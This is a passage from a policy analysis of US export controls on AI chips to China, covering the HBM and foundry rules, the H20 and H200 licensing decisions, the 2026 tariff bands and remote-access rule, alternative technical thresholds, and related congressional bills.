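The wording about the dominant function could also allow a seller to package several HBM stacks with a cheap processor, export the result as a processor, and leave the buyer to remove the stacks. BIS would probably not accept that such a package is mainly for processing, but the note contains no test for this, such as a minimum TPP per gigabyte of memory.

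### The foundry rule of January 2025

Besides memory, a Chinese AI chip needs a logic die from an advanced foundry. Because foundries can't easily check a chip's TPP, a Chinese company could order dies through a front company that gave false specifications. The 2023 warning sign, which was that a chip had more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, was too narrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that chips with fewer transistors could meet 3A090.

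The H100 has about 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,824, or roughly 200 points of TPP per billion transistors. At that rate, a chip would need about 24 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 4,800.

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. If a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made on a process of 16 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip is a datacenter chip covered by 3A090.a. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

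1. A trusted designer states the chip's TPP and performance density, and these are below the limits. BIS approved 33 designers at the start, among them Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. Other designers from Taiwan and allied countries could count as "authorized" if they supplied information about themselves, which the foundry passed on to BIS.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and confirms that it has few enough transistors.
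3. An approved packaging company does the same. The first list had 24.

For the second and third routes, the limit is initially 30 billion transistors in the finished package, with or without HBM. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028. The increases presumably allow for ordinary processors, which gain transistors with each generation but rarely use HBM.

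The foundry estimates a die's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimeter. On a TSMC process that fits 224 million, a die reaches 30 billion transistors at 134 mm², compared with about 265 mm² on a process half as dense. The estimate may be well above the true number, so in close cases the foundry can use design software to count more exactly.

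Like HBM, transistor count is a proxy for AI performance, and the foundry can verify it without trusting the customer, but it is a rough one. At the H100's TPP per transistor, a chip with 8 billion transistors can have a TPP of 1,600 and enough performance density to meet 3A090.a, so a small AI chip can be far below the threshold of 30 billion transistors. Many harmless processors are above that threshold, and BIS relied on the lists of trusted designers so that those processors could still ship.

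The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since changed who can use these routes. Designers who wanted to stay authorized originally had to apply for approval by April 13, 2026, but BIS (2026) extended the deadline to December 31. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, then reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a license for advanced chips. A guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that this change affects chips from designers who are neither approved nor authorized, and that the remaining routes depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

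### Where Huawei gets its memory

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 control took effect, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, largely using this stock and smuggled parts. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026.

Its estimate for Huawei's 2026 production shows how the company has spread its chips over different kinds of memory:

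| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Not HBM; probably slower Chinese DRAM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Remaining stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16 percent of these chips use Chinese HBM, and half use no HBM. These estimates come from a model with uncertain inputs, although the total of 1.5 million matches the number Huawei reportedly expects to ship.

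The two versions of the Ascend 950 are the clearest sign that the shortage has affected chip design. They share the same compute die, but the 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the older 910C, while the 950DT has 4. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier H20 example, reading the weights once takes 44 milliseconds on a 950PR and 17.5 on a 950DT, which matches the H20. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for decode. The 950PR's memory type is likely but not certain, because Epoch AI infers it from the chip's specifications and a purported photograph.

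The 950PR is also an example of an AI chip without HBM. Its two compute dies are about 400 mm² each, on a process with 113 million transistors per square millimeter, so together they would hold up to 90 billion transistors. A chip with that many transistors would fail the foundry test for that reason alone, even under the limit for 2029.

How soon Chinese HBM can fill the gap depends mainly on CXMT, the country's largest memory maker. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, and cited analysts who put the company three to four years behind the leaders. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* described plans for mass production in 2026 and Chinese-made machines for assembling the stacks. But in January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* still placed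 CXMT in early verification, with mass production delayed. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, citing ZDNet Korea, later reported that mass production within the year looked unlikely.

Epoch AI's forecast is more optimistic about CXMT than these last two reports. It assumes CXMT's monthly HBM capacity grows from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. If mass production slips, Huawei will make fewer than 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026.

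Even with the faster growth, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, that figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei in 2026, and the forecast for 2028 is 11 times. Huawei's chips are also several times slower than Nvidia's, because its foundry can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI identifies memory as the current limit on how many chips Huawei can make, but expects chip performance to become the larger problem around 2028.

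### Did the rule come too late?

BIS began restricting AI chips in October 2022 but did not restrict HBM for another 26 months, although HBM was already part of the warning sign it gave foundries in 2023. After BIS published the control, exporters still had until December 31, 2024, to comply. Chinese companies used the time to buy the 10 million HBM stacks.

Huawei's 800,000 chips in 2025 and the 430,000 910Cs expected in 2026 add up to about 1.2 million, within the range the stockpile could support. Some of these chips used smuggled HBM, but the stockpile seems to have kept Huawei supplied for well over a year after the rule. An earlier control would probably have forced the company to split its product line sooner, when CXMT was even less ready to supply HBM.

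The delay only postponed the control's effect, because Huawei's stockpile is running out and becoming outdated. Most of the Samsung memory was HBM2E, which doesn't fit the 950DT, so Huawei has to put what is left into an older chip. By late 2026, the company depends on CXMT and smugglers for the HBM in any new chip.

BIS was also slow to restrict the means of making HBM. Its definition of advanced DRAM determines which Chinese memory factories face equipment restrictions, and the earlier version, based on the spacing of circuit features, didn't capture HBM. The December 2024 rule replaced it with limits on the size of a memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimeter. BIS took the new figures from a theoretical industry model, and six weeks later it found that they didn't match the chips factories made. The January 2025 rule tightened both figures and added a criterion aimed at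 HBM, more than 3,000 vertical connections per die. It also corrected an eightfold error in a note where BIS had confused gigabytes with gigabits.

About a year after the control, AI Frontiers judged that it was having an effect but had serious gaps. Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM through loopholes, and they had bought tools for making it themselves. The tools may matter more, because CXMT can keep producing stacks for years with machines it already owns, whereas a smuggled stack goes into only one chip.

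## When did memory bandwidth become a limit on whole AI chips?

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. The chip was still below every threshold in ECCN 3A090, which had not changed. The requirement was based on memory bandwidth, which BIS had never used to restrict a whole chip, and on interconnect bandwidth, which BIS had dropped from 3A090 in 2023.

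### The April 2025 letters

According to NVIDIA's securities filing, the requirement covers the H20 and "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It applies to sales to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies with headquarters or a parent company in any of those countries. The government said it was worried that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China. On April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

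The wording doesn't include a measure of arithmetic performance, so Nvidia couldn't get the H20 under the limit by disabling more of its arithmetic units, as it had done to meet the 2023 rule. It would have had to slow the memory, which was the H20's main selling point.

The letter took effect without the month's notice that BIS had given in 2023, and it left Nvidia with a large stock of chips made for one market. The company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments, but Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the actual charge was $4.5 billion, about equal to H20 sales that quarter. AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) put the possible cost at up to $800 million and said that the company would apply for licenses but might not get them.

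Neither filing gives a numerical limit. The H20's memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, so under a literal reading of Nvidia's filing, a chip with 3,900 would have been allowed.

### The limits that Intel gave its customers

The numbers came out through Intel, which sold its own AI accelerators, the Gaudi series, in China. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* carries a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report on what Intel had told its customers there. A chip would need a license if it reached any one of these limits:

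- 1,400 gigabytes per second of total DRAM bandwidth
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of input-output bandwidth
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two added together

TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) gives the same figures, but it also relies on the Financial Times, so the two accounts count as one source. BIS did not publish the limits, but the reported figures are probably right. Like the wording in Nvidia's filing, they cover memory, interconnect and a combination of the two. Intel told its customers about the limits the same week Nvidia got its notice. A few months later, Nvidia prepared a chip whose memory bandwidth would be hard to explain without a limit of 1,400.

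Intel was in much the same position as Nvidia. It had planned two versions of its Gaudi 3 for China, each capable of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to TechNode (2024). That gives each a TPP of 2,368, the same as the H20's. Their memory bandwidth was 3,700 gigabytes per second, 2.6 times the reported limit.

The third limit, an unusual one, applies to the sum of a chip's memory bandwidth and input-output bandwidth. A chip with 1,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 800 of input-output bandwidth would be well below both separate limits, but it would need a license because its total is 1,800. Without the third limit, a designer could have come close to both separate limits, for a total of nearly 2,500. With it, a chip near the memory limit can have only about 300 of input-output bandwidth, and a chip near the input-output limit can have only about 600 of memory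 bandwidth.

The total of memory and input-output bandwidth is a poor measure of performance, because memory and links are bottlenecks for different work. Limiting the total does make one workaround harder. A designer could attach part of the memory through the chip's input-output ports and argue that the traffic on those ports isn't memory bandwidth, but that traffic would still count toward the total.

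Here are the reported limits applied to the imaginary chip and three real ones, counting NVLink and PCIe in both directions, as the 2022 rule did:

| Chip | Memory (GB/s) | Input-output (GB/s) | Total (GB/s) | Limits reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4,000 | 1,028 | 5,028 | Memory and total |
| Imaginary chip | 1,000 | 800 | 1,800 | Total only |
| V100 | 900 | 332 | 1,232 | None |
| L20 | 864 | 64 | 928 | None |

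Counted this way, the H20's links are slightly below the limit of 1,100 gigabytes per second, so its memory bandwidth puts the chip over the limit on the total. With the same links, Nvidia would have had to cut memory bandwidth by 83 percent, to about 670 gigabytes per second, to get under that total.

The memory limit allows a chip only one HBM3 stack at full speed, because one stack supplies up to 819 gigabytes per second and two supply up to 1,638. The H20's replacement was therefore likely to use ordinary graphics memory.

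### The RTX Pro 6000D

Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, did use graphics memory. It was a version of a workstation card from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. Reuters reported in August 2025 that its memory bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes per second. The standard RTX Pro 6000 has 1,792.

The Chinese version is thus 22 percent slower than the original and 0.1 percent below the limit that Intel had described. That limit seems to be the only likely reason for the figure. The card has no NVLink, and its PCIe connection adds about 128 gigabytes per second, for a total of 1,526, which is below 1,700.

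Outsiders had trouble guessing the limit. In May 2025 the investment bank Jefferies estimated the memory bandwidth limit at 1,700 to 1,800 gigabytes per second, and another forecast put the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's new chip at about 1,700. Both figures may reflect the limit on total bandwidth rather than the limit on memory bandwidth alone.

In the earlier example of a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, the H20 reads the weights once in 17.5 milliseconds and the RTX Pro 6000D takes 50 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 57 tokens per second on the H20 and 20 on the newer card. The 2023 thresholds already limited the prefill speed of unlicensed chips, and after April 2025 these chips were slow in decode as well.

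### How the H20 and then the H200 came back

The H20 restriction lasted about three months in its strict form. In July 2025 the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Fortune (2025) linked the reversal to the trade truce between the United States and China. The license requirement stayed in place, but the government began to grant licenses.

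In August the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay it 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. The legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging a fee for a license application. Fortune reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said at the end of the month that the government had still not published a regulation implementing the arrangement. A few Chinese customers had their licenses by then, but Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter ending in July.

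The Chinese government then discouraged the purchases that Washington had just allowed. On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials pressed companies to avoid the chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*. That is about 1 percent of H20 sales in the quarter when the letter arrived.

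On December 8, 2025, President Trump went much further by announcing that the government would allow sales of the H200. It has 6.7 times the H20's TPP, 1.2 times its memory bandwidth and the same link speed. In eight months the government had gone from blocking the H20 because of its bandwidth to allowing a chip that matches or beats it on every measure in the April notice. No technical argument about memory bandwidth explains both decisions, which differed because the government had changed its view of whether selling to China was a good idea.

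### The dispute over sales

The official reason for the April letter was the risk that the chips would be used in supercomputers, and that concern has some basis. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of the limits on supercomputers. It said that DeepSeek's cluster was probably in breach too, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

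BIS's supercomputer limit is 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The H20 is very slow at 64 bits but performs about 44 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so around 4,500 H20s in one hall would reach the 32-bit limit. A large Chinese company could easily have a cluster of that size. The claim about DeepSeek is less certain. Its 2,048 H800s reach only about 137 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but they exceed 200 several times over if the reduced-precision TF32 format counts as 32-bit, as it did under the bits × TOPS measure.

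Twenty national security specialists, including former deputy national security advisor Matt Pottinger, criticized the July reversal in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They argued that the H20 would speed up China's work on frontier AI because it was so well suited to running models. The evidence on decode and reinforcement learning supports their view that the chip was useful, at least for companies that also had stronger chips for training.

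Defenders of the sales could answer that Chinese companies already had access to better hardware. Until November 2026 they could rent the newest Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, so an H20 at home added less than its specifications suggest. This is a fair point about the best-connected companies but less convincing about total supply, since Chinese customers were buying H20s at a rate of $4.6 billion a quarter and presumably did not consider them redundant.

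The case for selling AI chips to China is about who will supply the country in ten years. Most AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and adapting it to other companies' chips takes time and skilled engineers. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips, they keep improving software for those chips, and Huawei has fewer customers to pay for its next generation of chips. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

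This argument depends on Nvidia chips replacing Chinese ones, which mostly didn't happen in 2025 and 2026. Huawei's output was limited by how much HBM it could get, and it would probably have found buyers for everything it made, so an H20 or H200 sold to Alibaba added to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. The argument becomes stronger if Chinese memory production grows and Huawei has to compete for customers, so it applies better to 2030 than to 2026.

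The plan to keep China dependent also works only if China's government goes along with it, and neither side in Washington can change that. Beijing had obvious reasons not to go along. It let companies buy some American chips while pushing them toward domestic ones, which is roughly what a government would do to get the computing power and avoid the dependence. On balance, the security case looks better in the short run, while the case for selling relies on a long-run effect that Beijing was working to prevent.

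### The January 2026 rule

On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the thresholds for the H200 policy. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This was the first limit BIS had published on the memory bandwidth of a whole chip.

ECCN 3A090 still determines whether a chip needs a license, with the same thresholds as in 2023, including the TPP limit of 4,800. The new figures, including the TPP of 21,000, determine only how BIS treats the license application. A datacenter chip with a TPP of 10,000 still needs a license, but its maker now has a chance of getting one.

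The H20 is outside 3A090, and its license requirement comes from the April 2025 letter, so the January policy may not apply to it.

BIS's definition of total DRAM bandwidth covers all of a chip's DRAM, whether HBM in the same package or graphics memory on the board. If the chip reaches some memory over its external links, that traffic has to count as either DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so a designer can't leave it uncounted by relabeling it. The definition closes the same gap that the sum test covered in April.

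Applicants must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the memory in its package and its peak power consumption, but BIS sets no limit on any of them.

The other conditions do a lot of the work:

- Total exports of the product to China and Macau can't exceed 50 percent of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States, measured in TPP.
- Exports must not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
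- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, and confirm the specifications.
- The buyer can't be a military user, and must screen its own cloud customers.
- The applicant must list remote users in China and seven other countries, and cloud users can't pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed on the license, unless BIS agrees.

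The 50 percent cap rules out any chip made only for China, as the H20 was, whatever its specifications, because half of zero American sales is zero. BIS doesn't state this consequence. According to the rule's summary, chips must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, although this requirement isn't in the regulation itself. For three years Nvidia had responded to each rule by designing a special version for China. The January rule favors the standard product and gives Nvidia little reason to design another China version.

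The limits are closer to the specifications of AMD's chip than to those of Nvidia's. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1 percent below the limit, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, 8 percent below. The H200 is about 25 percent below both limits. BIS seems to have set each limit just above the stronger of the two chips on that measure, as it had set the earlier thresholds just below the A100.

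The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a chip shipped directly from there to China would still face a presumption of denial. To qualify for the easier review, each chip must enter the United States, where the government can tax it on arrival, and pass through the laboratory before export.

### The tariff bands

That tax is how the government collects the 25 percent that Trump had announced in December. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which had been a problem for the 15 percent arrangement. Trump's proclamation of January 14, 2026, applies it to chips in two narrow bands, which use the same two measures as the BIS rule:

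| Provision | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | Below 21,000 | Below 6,500 |
| Tariff, first band | Above 14,000 and below 17,500 | Above 4,500 and below 5,000 |
| Tariff, second band | Above 20,800 and below 21,100 | Above 5,800 and below 6,200 |

The H200 falls within the first band and the MI325X within the second. The tariff exempts chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses, so it applies mainly to chips passing through the United States on their way abroad.

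| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for China | In a tariff band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Case by case | No |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case by case | Yes, the first |
| MI300X | About 20,900 | 5,300 | Case by case | No |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case | Yes, the second |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial | No |

The export thresholds have no upper limit, because a more capable chip should never get easier treatment than a weaker one. The tariff bands have a minimum and a maximum on each measure, so a more capable chip can fall outside them. Nvidia's main Blackwell chip, the B200, isn't taxed for this reason. Exempting a more capable chip would be absurd in a security rule, but it is harmless in a tax on two products, because BIS would probably block B200 exports to China anyway.

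The older H100 and MI300X are a gap because they qualify for the easier review but fall outside the tariff. On paper, an H200 with its memory slowed by a little over 6 percent would escape the tariff too. But the BIS rule requires the applicant to explain any change in specifications since launch, and the 50 percent cap would count only American sales of the slowed version, which would have none.

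The April 2025 letters used memory bandwidth to determine which chips needed a license. Each of these 2026 measures uses it differently than the letters did. The tariff uses it mostly to identify a product, since the H100 and H200 have the same TPP and differ only in memory.

### Remote access and the state of sales

In November 2026 the government turned to chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access took effect on November 19. It requires a license for chips going to any data center worldwide if the exporter knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12,000,000 across linked data centers. About 760 H200s reach it, and DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had 2.7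 times that much. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. The threshold doesn't include memory bandwidth, and the rule covers only chips in 3A090 and related entries, so H20s don't count. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) mentions that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote and directed the rule.

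Direct sales of the H200 were lower than either side expected, even though BIS approved many licenses. By May 11, 2026, it had approved the sale of 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That would be enough for about 430 clusters the size of DeepSeek's. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pushed his staff to approve H200 applications, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to reporting by The Information summarized in Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US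 official* (2026).

Beijing was the main obstacle. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licenses came in August. Even then, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

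Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Reuters reported that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. If the $2.4 billion had covered all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the H200's price, so either Nvidia had not recorded most of them as sales that quarter or the estimate is too high.

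On November 17, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. The halt covers both the H20 and the H200. No new American limit on either chip caused it. Nvidia told the Associated Press that it had stopped despite its existing approvals, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that no further restrictions on the older chips were needed. The January policy and the April 2025 license requirement remain in force.

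## Would other parameters have worked better?

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China because BIS limited arithmetic and density but not memory. A limit on a different parameter might have blocked those sales, but it might also have restricted harmless chips or been just as easy to design around. Computer architects have begun to study this problem by searching for the fastest chip the rules allow.

### The best chip the rules allow

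The first such study, *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025), from Princeton University, identified which chip features the rules limit, then searched the compliant designs for those that run language models fastest. The best designs outperformed a restricted chip by 4 percent in prefill and 27 percent in decode. The decode gain is larger because the rules cap arithmetic, which limits prefill, while designers could freely raise memory bandwidth, which speeds up decode. These figures are estimates for hypothetical chips, but the H20 is a real chip that also combines limited arithmetic with high memory bandwidth.

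The study also found that TPP alone is a poor guide to how fast a chip runs a language model. The V100 and the L4, for example, have nearly equal TPPs but very different memory bandwidths. Ning and Wentzlaff combined existing measures with limits on a chip's architecture and checked how widely the speeds of the remaining designs varied. The best combination made the spread up to 42.4 times narrower than TPP alone did, so a regulator could predict much better what a chip just below the limits can do. That figure is a best case, though, and designers would respond to the new limits as they did to the old ones.

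The same approach could replace the test of whether a maker designed or marketed a chip for datacenters. Ning and Wentzlaff argue that a rule could describe gaming chips by architectural features that keep them slow at AI. This would end the odd treatment of the RTX 4090D, which BIS allows as a gaming card but would restrict as a datacenter card. It would also have a drawback for Nvidia, whose gaming cards use their tensor cores to sharpen images and generate extra frames.

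In his doctoral thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, Ning (2025) remarks that the current rules seem counterintuitive to chip architects. Engineers normally try to minimize silicon area, whereas the density test favors a larger die.

Searching for loopholes is also getting easier. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) reports that automated systems found chip architectures two to three times better than human designs, and proposes a system that would assess thousands of candidates a week. A company could give such a system the BIS thresholds as constraints, though the paper isn't about export rules. If gains of that size were possible within those thresholds, the 27 percent would look low.

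### Four other tests

BIS could have added any of four tests to its limits on TPP and density:

| Added test | Capability it catches | Harmless chips it catches | How to verify it | Easiest redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | Decode | Top gaming cards, some new server processors | Data sheet or a short test | Slower memory |
| Memory capacity | Large models on few chips | Workstation cards, server processors | Data sheet or a count of memory chips | Less memory per chip, more chips |
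| Interconnect bandwidth | Work spread over many chips | Some network chips | Data sheet or a short test | Slower links |
| Benchmark speed | Whatever the benchmark runs | Few, if the benchmark is well chosen | Laboratory test with agreed software | Poor software at launch |

Suppose a company makes a chip with the H20's memory and links but only 96 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, about two-thirds of the H20's speed. Its TPP is 1,536, so the 2023 rule doesn't restrict it whatever its die area. For a single user of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, it produces 57 tokens per second, the same as the H20. It takes 1.5 seconds to process a 2,000-token prompt, compared with 0.95 on the H20.

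A memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second, as in the April 2025 letters, covers this chip. To avoid it, the company would have to slow the memory by 65 percent, which would cut the chip's output to 20 tokens per second.

In 2023 this limit would have affected very few products besides datacenter accelerators. The RTX 4090 has a memory bandwidth of 1,008 gigabytes per second, but its successor, the RTX 5090, has 1,792, so the rule would now need an exemption for gaming cards. In August 2025 Nvidia released a version of the 5090 for China with 1,344, which suggests the government was applying the limit to gaming cards too. The bandwidth of server processors is also rising, and AMD has announced 1,600 for Venice, its next one.

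A limit on DRAM bandwidth also misses chips that keep a model in SRAM, which is fast memory built into the processor die. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes two such designs. Groq's chip has hundreds of megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of about 80 terabytes per second, and Cerebras's wafer-sized chip has tens of gigabytes. Both do enough arithmetic to exceed the TPP limit, but a slower chip of this type might stay under it. Such a chip would be awkward to use, because a 70-gigabyte model would need 280 chips with 250 megabytes each.

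**Memory capacity.** If the limit were 64 gigabytes, the hypothetical chip would need a license because it has 96. But the bandwidth of an HBM stack depends on its data lines, not on the number of dies in it. The company could use stacks half as tall and sell a chip with 48 gigabytes and the same bandwidth. A customer would then need two chips to hold the model, but each would read only half the weights, so the pair could decode almost twice as fast as the original chip.

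Memory capacity is easy to read off a data sheet, but it can be changed after export. Workshops in China have doubled the memory of RTX 4090s to 48 gigabytes by replacing the memory chips.

**Interconnect bandwidth.** The hypothetical chip's links total 1,028 gigabytes per second, below the 1,100 in the April 2025 letters but above the 600 in the 2022 rule. If BIS brought back 600 as a separate limit, the company could slow NVLink to 400, as Nvidia did for the H800. The model fits on one chip, so it would run as fast as before.

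**Benchmark speed.** A benchmark measures the performance a customer gets, but the result for this chip depends on the task. In single-user decode it is about 20 percent faster than an H100 on paper, while in prefill it runs at a tenth of the H100's speed. A rule would therefore need at least two tests, and BIS would have to choose the model, the number of users and the prompt length. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight accelerators, measured latency, throughput, power consumption and energy efficiency. A regulator would have to decide how much weight to give each of these measures.

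Benchmark results also change after a chip is sold. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* found that AMD's chips were competitive with Nvidia's with some of the main software optimizations, but not with all of them together. AMD planned to fix this. Under a benchmark rule, a chip could pass because its software was poor, then exceed the limit after a free update. The chipmaker would have a reason to delay the update until after the sale.

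BIS could partly avoid this by using a simulator. *LLMCompass* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) presents one that estimates how fast a chip could run a language model, working from its description and assuming the software schedules the work as well as possible. Using it would remove the reward for bad software, but exporters would have to trust a complicated program instead of doing one multiplication.

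Of the four, a memory bandwidth limit would have been the best addition in 2023. It would have caught the H20, exporters could have checked it easily, and it would have affected few harmless products at the time. It should be an "or" test, because a company could avoid an "and" test by cutting arithmetic, as in the hypothetical chip. An interconnect limit is a useful supplement because it makes chips with slower memory harder to combine. Benchmarks would be more useful to BIS for checking whether its thresholds still make sense than for deciding on individual exports.

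But none of these tests limits how many chips a customer buys. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* examined the B30A, a smaller relative of the B300 that Nvidia hoped to sell in China. It calculated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster with the same arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth. Making each chip smaller therefore raises the cost of a cluster only modestly, as long as the smaller chip is of the same generation and has good links.

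### The thresholds in Congress's bills

Members of Congress have mostly taken BIS's measures and tried to write them into law. The first version of the GAIN AI Act, in the Congressional Record (2025) for September, stated a policy of denying licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The version of November 6, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would require a license for any datacenter chip that meets one of these conditions:

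- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more
- at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of total DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 of interconnect bandwidth, or 1,700 for the two combined

The first three conditions cover the same chips as the two tiers of the 2023 rule. The fourth uses the same numbers that Intel reportedly gave its Chinese customers in April 2025, which makes the press report more credible unless the bill's drafters took the numbers from it. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* pointed out that the bill would cover the H20 through thresholds such as memory bandwidth.

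The bill's main purpose was to put American customers first. Before selling to China, a company would have had to offer the chips publicly to American buyers for at least 15 business days. Congress left the bill out of that year's defense legislation.

The SAFE Chips Act of December 2025 took a simpler approach. It would make the Commerce Department deny licenses for advanced chips for at least 30 months, after which the executive branch could update the parameters, according to a summary by Senator Ricketts (2025), one of its sponsors. The bill defines TPP and performance density by the version of 3A090 in force the day before enactment, so BIS couldn't loosen the law by redefining them (U.S. Senate, 2025).

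The AI OVERWATCH Act has gone furthest. A House committee advanced it in January 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, divides datacenter chips into two classes. "Covered" chips meet the same conditions as in the GAIN AI Act. "Restricted" chips are covered chips that also meet one of three further conditions:

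- a TPP of 21,000 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 21 or more
- a first sale date after January 1, 2026, and enough TPP or density to meet the first three GAIN AI conditions

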